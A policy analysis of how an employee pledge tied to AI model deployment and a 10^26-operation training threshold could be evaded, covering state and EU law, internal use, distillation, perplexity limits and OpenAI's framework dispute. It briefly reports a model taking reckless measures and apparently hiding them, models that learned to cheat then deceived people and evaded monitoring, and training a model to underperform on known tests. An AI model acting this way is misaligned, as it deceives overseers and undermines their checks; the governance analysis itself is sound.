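The company's lawyers would find better support in two state laws. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party", and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. Both laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The sample pledge uses that figure too, so a lawyer could argue that the signers took it from these laws and meant "deploys" in the same sense.

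Both laws do regulate internal use, but not under the term "deploy". A large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The last five words would be unnecessary if "deploy" already included internal use. New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state.

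Neither law existed when Apollo published its report in April 2025. California enacted SB 53 that September. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December and its replacement on March 27, 2026. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The broad reading of "deploy" has therefore become harder to defend in the United States. SB 53 requires a yearly review of three of its definitions, including "frontier model" but not "deploy".

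The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, defines deployment most narrowly, as release "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper point out that its ban on deploying a model without complying could therefore never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

European law covers more. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper read the EU AI Act's duties as applying when a company puts an AI system into service, including "for own use". But the Act treats general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them, and its article on scope mentions such models only when a company places them on the market. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company's own model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A lab that wants a model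 to do research has to connect it to tools and infrastructure, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in serious internal use.

The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It adds that models posing systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development doesn't qualify. They rely for much of this on a paper by Matteo Pistillo, who also co-wrote the Apollo report, so their work and that report don't independently support the broad reading. They also acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested.

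| Law | What counts as deployment | What a large developer owes for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Giving a third party access | A published account of how it manages the risk, and a confidential summary to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses |
| New York RAISE Act | Giving a third party access | Much the same, but the state must agree to any other schedule, and the developer must file a disclosure statement |
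| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Putting a system into service, including "for own use" | Risk assessment "along the entire model lifecycle" if the model poses systemic risk |
| Federal bill | Release outside the developer's custody | Code, data and model weights if regulators ask for them |

The Code of Practice, which sets out how signatories can meet the Act's duties on models, also requires a detailed report on each model placed on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for models used only in-house, regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the lab would probably need to provide the detailed report too.

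### When internal use begins

If a pledge copied the phrase "use it extensively internally" from the state laws, people could dispute what "extensively" means. Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines the word, whether by hours, number of users or how far the company depends on the work. A lab with 200 researchers using a model every day could argue that this wasn't extensive use because most of its staff didn't have the model yet.

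A public release happens on a known date, but internal use can grow gradually. A few people try the model, a team adopts it, someone connects it to the training code, and after a month the lab depends on it without having decided to deploy it. Kwon and Casper also describe a company that assesses a system in January, then keeps tuning it and giving it new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to disclose.

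Signers couldn't rely on the state to tell them about internal use, because California exempts the summaries of such use from its public records law. The summaries also describe the company's own assessments without including the underlying data. They are due every three months, so a lab could use a model internally for six weeks and release it before the next summary was due.

Employees may still find out about internal use sooner than they would about training compute, because a sudden improvement in their coding assistant is some evidence of it. A lab could prevent this by limiting the model to a small team. Members of that team would also take a risk by speaking up. California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include an engineer who only uses the model. According to Kwon and Casper, New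 York's law has no equivalent protection.

### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of Claude Mythos Preview would damage the company's infrastructure. This was the first time it had held such a review before using a model internally. The model passed, and staff got access on February 24. Anthropic published the system card on April 7, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model, so the company had been using the model for 42 days before announcing it. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic wrote that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with wider permissions and "less frequent human-interaction" than it allowed earlier models.

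Suppose the sample pledge had been in force, the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and an outside evaluator had reported on March 17. The company would say it deployed the model in April, when it gave a few partners access, and that the report came in time. The signers would say the company deployed the model on February 24, three weeks before the report, and that they should have stopped work that day.

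Those six weeks may not have led to what signers of such a pledge would fear. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is compressing two years of AI progress into one. The company concluded that the model couldn't do this, but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. Seven months later, METR found a near doubling, which suggests that Anthropic's newer models may be close to the threshold, although the two organizations may not measure progress in the same way.

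The 24-hour review also missed the model's most concerning behavior. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes Anthropic's acknowledgment that this behavior emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. In rare cases, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and some earlier versions seemed to hide this. The model was already alarming its makers during internal use, which is a reason to count that use as deployment. It also suggests that an outside evaluator who had to report before anyone used the model might miss the same behavior.

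### The case for keeping a model inside

On November 24, Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

There are good safety reasons for holding a model back. In tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. If Anthropic had released it to everyone, attackers could have used it before anyone fixed the flaws. The company instead gave it to a few partners for cyber defense, and noted that its safety policy had not required this restriction. A lab also knows who its employees are, and can log what they do and withdraw access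 at once.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for its own use of its models. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Kwon and Casper argue that a lab's best internal model is also an especially valuable target for thieves, while competition discourages the lab from taking the time to protect it properly.

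*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has since paused the general release of new advanced models. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model.

Safety is a reason not to sell a dangerous model, but it doesn't justify using the model for AI research before anyone outside the company has reviewed it. A lab that would have kept the model in-house even without a pledge has adapted honestly, but its research speeds up just as much as if it were trying to get around the red line. A pledge that covered only public release would make matters worse, because a lab unsure about a model could avoid a walkout by using it internally, where safeguards are weaker and fewer people are watching.

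### Naming internal use

The anti-avoidance clause in the longer version of the pledge applies to a company that "uses" an unreviewed model. But it excuses conduct that a reasonable person could regard as a reasonable way to comply, and a company could cite the definition in two state laws to show that its reading was reasonable. It would be safer to replace the word:

> We will stop capabilities work for three months if the company gives outsiders access to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or uses it internally, except to test it or make it safer, before an outside evaluator has reported on it.

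The pledge's definition of "outsiders" would have to exclude evaluators. The exception for internal use also has to stay narrow. California and New York don't count third-party access as deployment if its main purpose is "developing or evaluating" the model. A pledge can safely exempt evaluation, but if it also exempted development, a lab could describe almost any research with the model as development.

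The new wording also has drawbacks. A lab has to run a model during training to see how it performs and reward good answers, so the signers would need to say that this doesn't count as use. While it waited for the report, the lab couldn't use its best model to study the safety of other models or find flaws in its own software. If a single engineer used the model to fix a bug, hundreds of people would have to stop work for three months. That raises r, the chance of a mistaken walkout, and gives the company less reason to avoid crossing the red line.

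Signers could reduce these drawbacks by listing the tasks they object to. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators look at what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. For this pledge, the list might include designing or running AI experiments, writing code for training systems and producing training data. Regulators would have trouble checking what a company tells them, but the people who do this work would know which model they were using. The list would still need limits, because labs have used models for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently, and few signers would walk out over that.

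A limit on the number of users would be easier to check. The pledge could let 25 named people use the model before the report, which would allow for testing. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much work the model does, because one researcher can run thousands of copies at once.

Another option is to limit the total computing power the lab uses to run the model. Kwon and Casper expect such a limit to be harder to game, though it might not track risk closely. The signers would have to choose the figure carefully, because a limit that sounds strict can still allow a lot of use. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and the signers allow 10^24 operations, which is 1% of the training threshold. The lab could then process 500 billion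 tokens. If an AI agent uses 10 million tokens a day, that is enough for 1,000 agents to work for 50 days, longer than Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it. A limit of 10^22 would allow 1,000 agents to work for half a day.

### A wait before the model helps build the next one

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with a different kind of limit, under which a lab would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build its successors. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it, according to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). During that time, a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not "be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models".

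As an experiment, Anthropic has committed not to use a new frontier model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during the first 14 days after training (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

This approach suits the pledge's purpose because it restricts the use that the signers fear and doesn't depend on what "deploy" means. The lab could still use the model for safety and security work from the first day. Anyone who knew when training had finished would also know when the wait was due to end.

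The wait would slow progress only modestly, because the lab would continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. His longer estimate assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The two analyses aren't independent, since both use a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for. Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate, and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

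Signers of the sample pledge would care more about what happened during the wait, because they want someone to review the model. A lab could let 14 days pass without showing it to anyone, so the pledge should require both the report and a minimum wait. Fourteen days would also be too short for the panel in the anti-avoidance clause, which has 14 days to rule after signers ask it to. Even if they asked on the first day, the wait could end before the panel answered. With a 60-day wait, the same request would leave at least 46 days after the panel's ruling.

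The wording of Anthropic's commitment also leaves room to design around it. An engineer could use the new model to rebuild the lab's monitoring software, and the improvements might also speed up experiments, even though the work wasn't "aimed at" capabilities. Under Amodei's proposed law, someone would also have to decide whether a model was "significantly" more capable than the last. Signers should write the length of the wait into the pledge instead of tying it to the company's policy.

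A longer wait protects the signers more but costs the company more. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted 14. The Straits Times took the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. In the model, a longer wait raises B, the value to the company of going ahead at once. A group of signers large enough to enforce a 14-day wait might therefore be too small to enforce a 90-day one.

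## Whether a limit on training still limits capability

Even if the sample pledge covers internal use, it applies only to a model "trained with more than 10^26 operations". That threshold was a fair proxy for capability when the surest way to get a more capable model was a bigger training run. Labs now have other ways to improve a model, some of which add no training operations. Labs use these methods because they are cheap or effective, whether or not anyone has drawn a red line. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

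### Where the operations go

Labs train a language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the lab adjusts the model to predict each next token in a huge body of text. The lab then fine-tunes the model on smaller amounts of specially chosen material. Much of this later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a test, and the lab adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

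A trained model uses computing power whenever someone runs it, and the lab can vary how much. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and often does better the longer it works. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing power as the company's smallest reasoning model.

"Trained with" clearly includes pretraining and excludes use of the finished model. Reinforcement learning ought to count too, but a lab could argue that the figure refers only to the main training run. A similar question arose under a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward that threshold.

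The omission seemed minor because fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining, but labs were already changing their methods. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce better models, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

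### Raising capability while the count stays low

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer whose existing model is below a threshold. Training a better model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer gives the existing model another round of general training and counts only that round toward the threshold. The lab in the earlier example does the same thing when it splits its training into two runs, and it might also dispute whether the result is a new model.

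One proposal would count later training only when it uses more than 15% of the computing used in the original training, so that routine adjustments stay exempt. The figure comes from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to the computing used to train it. Because results vary by about 1% by chance, the threshold is based on a 2% reduction in errors, which the equation says takes 14.4% more computing (0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144).

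If the sample pledge adopted this rule, a lab could follow a run of 9 × 10^25 with another 1.3 × 10^25 and reach 1.03 × 10^26 without setting off the trigger. The extra training matters mainly because it can improve a model far more than the same amount of pretraining would. The paper cites a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computing, so a pledge shouldn't exempt small additions.

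Distillation can save much more. A lab trains a large "teacher" model, has it produce text or answers, and uses them to train a "student" model that needs less computing. In 2025 Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that this might reduce the computing needed by up to about ten times. Their evidence came from older and mostly small models, with reductions ranging from 2.5 times to 50 times, and some results compared the two models' sizes instead of the operations used. The tenfold figure is therefore a rough estimate based on past results, and current methods may save more or less.

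Suppose a lab trains a teacher with 4 × 10^26 operations and doesn't release it. The teacher has a trillion parameters, so generating two trillion tokens of training text takes about 4 × 10^24 operations. The lab then uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a student on that text. If distillation cuts training compute by the full factor of ten, the student is as capable as a model trained from scratch with 4 × 10^26 operations. The lab uses the student for AI research without a report.

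| What the signers count | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Training the student and writing its training text | 4.4 × 10^25 | No |
| All of that and training the teacher | 4.44 × 10^26 | Yes |

Counting the computing used to generate the teacher's text makes little difference, because most of the computing went into training the teacher. The EU AI Act's preamble counts "synthetic data generation" as part of training compute, but Pistillo and Villalobos found that the Act doesn't make clear whether distillation counts when the teacher is below the threshold.

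A pledge that covered internal use might apply to the teacher, since the signers could list producing training data as a covered task. The lab could reply that it ran the teacher only as part of training the student, and that the signers had agreed to exempt running models during training.

A distilled model is also cheaper to run, so a lab may want one anyway, and the cost of the detour, a, can then be negative. If distillation saves the company 10 instead of costing it 10, the detour in the worked example is worthwhile whenever q, the chance of a walkout, is below 0.73.

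Labs can repeat the process. Ord describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. Before each move, the program searched through many possible continuations, which made it play better than it did without searching. DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves the search had found, and the improved program searched again. A language model that spends longer on each problem could supply training data for its successor in the same way. If each round took 3 × 10^25 operations, every model counted separately would be far below 10^26, but four rounds would take 1.2 × 10^26 in total.

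A lab can also enlarge a trained model instead of training a bigger one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that this would save 20% to 76% of the computing.

Extra computing used to run a model does not count toward its training total. Ord's rule of thumb is that running a model with ten times the computing improves it about as much as increasing its pretraining fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude). A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and run with ten times the usual computing would therefore perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^26. In Ord's more extreme example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when run with 10,000 times the usual computing.

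Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computing doesn't help, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as math and programming. Much AI research consists of programming, so it may benefit more than most work. But a lab pays for training once, whereas it pays for the additional computing every time it uses the model, so this workaround would be costly for a lab running thousands of AI agents. By contrast, spreading one training run across several data centers leaves the count unchanged and only makes the run harder for outsiders to notice.

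### Models the pledge would have missed anyway

A lab may not need to do anything unusual to stay below the figure. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that these included models that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so a narrow way of counting can't explain the low totals.

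Under the sample pledge, Anthropic could have used any of those models for AI research without an outside report, and the signers would have had no reason to stop work. The company had no such pledge to avoid. The pledge would have missed these models because its limit of 10^26 was too high for models this efficient.

Because of the word "most", the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. If they did, the pledge would still have covered the company's strongest models, but not those a step below.

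McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and that this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic called the figure a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June it has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. A company that had kept its training runs small to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for a threshold ten times lower, so efficiency seems the better explanation for the small runs.

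The disclosure also makes avoidance harder to detect, because efficient labs might produce a cluster of models just below 10^26 without trying.

### How a fixed figure ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

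C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from more computing, and b rises as training methods improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama model families, since each family used a single training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

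The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. The researchers also left out distilled models, whose low training counts would have distorted the comparison. The table starts with a model that needs 10^26 operations on the day the employees sign, and gives the number that would later produce an equally capable model:

| Time since signing | Sixfold improvement a year | Fiftyfold improvement a year |
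|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

At the sixfold rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months. If the right threshold is 10^25 today, it will be 10^24 by early 2028.

Holding training compute constant would slow progress without stopping it. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year to their capability score, more than half the 0.55 points a year that the frontier was gaining. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into training methods, even if training runs hardly grow.

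A lab that stays below a fixed limit therefore gives up less performance each year. In the model, *a* falls over time, so a pledge that deterred the detour when employees signed it may no longer deter it two years later.

### A limit on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure that uses pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it didn't see in training. To calculate the loss, a lab averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of about 0.92. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case 2.5.

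Pachocki wants AI developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers should not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

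A limit on loss would go out of date more slowly than one on training compute. If a lab cut its run from 2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 and recovered the performance through better pretraining, the improvement would show up in the loss. For much the same reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity far better than compute alone. The comment appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on thezvi's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Staff who run pretraining would also know the loss before reinforcement learning began, which would give signers some warning.

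Anthropic's reply was skeptical. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them:

- The loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning.
- A lab can change the number by altering how it trains the model or formats the test.
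- A limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

His figures support the first objection. They compare each model's pretraining loss with its score on Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

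A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites research on the danger of reinforcement learning that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could use the time spent under a limit to find better training methods.

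Anthropic has an interest in this dispute. It splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Davidmanheim points out that a simple comparison of loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. But Kaplan's strongest examples don't depend on comparing the two companies, because they are all OpenAI models whose losses OpenAI published.

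His examples also come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from work done after pretraining. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have affected the comparison. If the figures are right, a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and little else until 2026.

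A limit on training would matter more now because pretraining loss is falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The calculation uses results from 13 models that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code.

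### How much progress a loss limit would allow

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a loss limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and related their scores on Epoch's index to their release dates and the perplexity of their underlying pretrained models, adjusting for differences in how the models split text into tokens. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

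If the result applies to leading labs, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume this, especially if a limit left only later training and computing at the time of use as ways to improve. Labs would then put more effort into both, which could raise the 52%. But those methods might become less effective without better pretrained models to build on.

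OpenAI once improved faster than Ivanov's average, gaining 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 in about 11 months with almost no change in loss. However, Anthropic's index may not be on the same scale as Epoch's, and reasoning methods were new at the time.

The AI Futures Project considered whether labs could cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it would have assigned zero probability to a letter that appeared.

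An auditor would notice that trick, but a milder version could be useful to a lab. Suppose one token in every 1,000 of the test text belongs to a rare type, and the lab trains the model to give such tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each of these tokens adds about 20.7 to the sum of the logarithms, so together they raise the average loss by about 0.02. That would hide 11 months of improvement at OpenAI's old pace, or about seven weeks at the 2026 pace.

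Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data and train the model briefly to bring out abilities the lab had suppressed. They admit that some cases would be unclear. For example, a company might have sound reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to split text differently, and either change could affect the loss.

They still support the limit, provided that a reasonable third party decides whether labs have complied. The limit would slow development, and they expect people to notice the worst cheating and improve the standard. Their main reservation is that labs would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place. Someone could steal those methods, or a lab could use them all at once when the limit ended.

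A more serious concern for employees who signed the sample pledge is that a loss limit could slow AI progress in general without preventing the outcome they fear. This could happen if existing pretrained models are good enough for a lab to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, which Larsen and colleagues think is plausible.

### Rewording the trigger

The signers could keep a compute figure but count more of the work behind each model, and add a test of what the model can do:

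> We will count all operations used to train the model at any stage, any model it was built from, and any model that produced a substantial part of its training data. This pledge applies if the total exceeds 10^25 operations. It also applies if the model, using as much computing as the company normally gives it, matches the best model the company has today on AI research tests chosen by an outside evaluator.

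Cumulative counting is the easiest part to defend. The EU's threshold already refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. The same method would cover separate runs and enlarged models. It would also count training that makes a model safer, but that is usually a small part of the total.

Including teachers would raise the student in the earlier example from 4 × 10^25 to 4.44 × 10^26. But a lab might distill a dozen models from one large teacher, including one small enough for a phone and useless for AI research. Each model's count would include the teacher's total, so each would need a report. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest multiplying the student's own training compute by ten instead, to allow for what distillation saves. The student would then count as 4 × 10^26, while a phone model trained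 with 10^23 would count as only 10^24. The signers wouldn't need to know how the lab trained the teacher, but they would rely on an old estimate of the saving.

Lowering the figure to 10^25 would cover more of the Claude models that the original pledge would have missed, though not necessarily all, since some used far less than 10^26. It would also give the evaluator more models to review. At the end of 2024, about 20 known models exceeded 10^25 and none exceeded 10^26.

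The signers could make the limit fall automatically, but they might choose the wrong rate. Suppose they start at 10^25 and divide by six each year, while training efficiency only doubles. After two years the limit would be 2.8 × 10^23, when it should be 2.5 × 10^24. They would be threatening to stop work over models trained with a ninth of the compute they intended.

Comparing models by performance avoids that forecast. An early draft of SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Legislators removed this wording from the final version. The new clause uses a similar test, with the company's best current model as the standard. It would also cover gains from computing at the time of use, as long as the evaluator gives the model as much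 computing as the lab does. Ord warns that adding such computing to a training threshold would make the limit depend on how people use the model. That is harder for a regulator to check, but the signers already care about how the company uses the model.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If the lab ran the tests, it would face the pressure Karnofsky described to conclude that its model lacked the capabilities. It could also train the model to do badly on a known test, which is why the clause lets the evaluator choose the tests.

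Using both a figure and a test makes a design-around harder, because the lab has to stay below both, but either one could cause a mistaken walkout. If the figure alone does so with probability 0.03 and the test alone with probability 0.05, using both brings r to about 0.08. If the company puts q at 0.75, q − r is 0.67, still above the 0.6 needed to deter the detour in the worked example.

Kaplan proposes measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research, along with models' overall capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring. Of these, the effect on research is closest to the sample pledge's purpose. But a lab can observe that effect only after researchers have started using a model, so the signers can't use it to decide whether a new model needs a report first. They could still use it to find out that they had set the compute figure too high.

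Employees could also apply the limit to a whole company instead of to each model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the total computing a company uses to improve AI capabilities. A lab couldn't avoid that limit by dividing a training run or moving work to a teacher model, because both would count toward the same total. It might relabel capabilities work as safety research or product development, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up AI. Better training methods would still let the lab achieve more with the same amount of computing.

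Few employees could add up a whole company's computing, but outside evaluators might be able to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing and how much of its AI research is done by AI. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Signers at Anthropic could use the evaluators' figures in their pledge's trigger. The company could later withdraw the access, so the pledge would need to specify what happens if the figures stop.

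## Reclassifying the model or rewriting the rule

A lab can also get around the sample pledge without changing how it trains or uses its models. The pledge stops applying once "an outside evaluator has reported on" the model, so the lab can call a new system an update to one that an evaluator has already reviewed, or commission a review too limited to find much. If a pledge refers to the lab's safety framework, the lab can also interpret an unclear clause in its own favor, announce that a rule doesn't cover a certain class of model, or amend the framework.

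Between August 2025 and February 2026, critics accused OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic of using one or more of these methods on rules the companies had written themselves. Gallagher describes all four cases from the Midas Project's point of view.

### OpenAI's disputed condition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI's ability to improve itself. Once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to protect the company from a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

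On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards its framework sets for High cyber capability. But OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that the model had this ability.

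The phrase does appear in the framework, but in the column on risks, which explains that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could be dangerous in conjunction with long-range autonomy. The column on safeguards requires protection against misalignment and adds no condition. OpenAI can fairly argue that the safeguard exists to deal with the risk described beside it. Its critics can point to another table, which lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards were sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued the point in a safeguards report instead of using it as a reason not to produce one.

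The wording had already caused some doubt before it mattered for any OpenAI model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, interpreted the table as the critics later did, but qualified that interpretation with "probably".

OpenAI's reading also depended on the model's long-range autonomy, which it had no robust test for and judged by proxies. Outside testers reached conflicting results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. *Model Evaluation*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that the model couldn't complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios and was weak at long-term planning.

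Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy. The advisory group, which is made up of company leaders, also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

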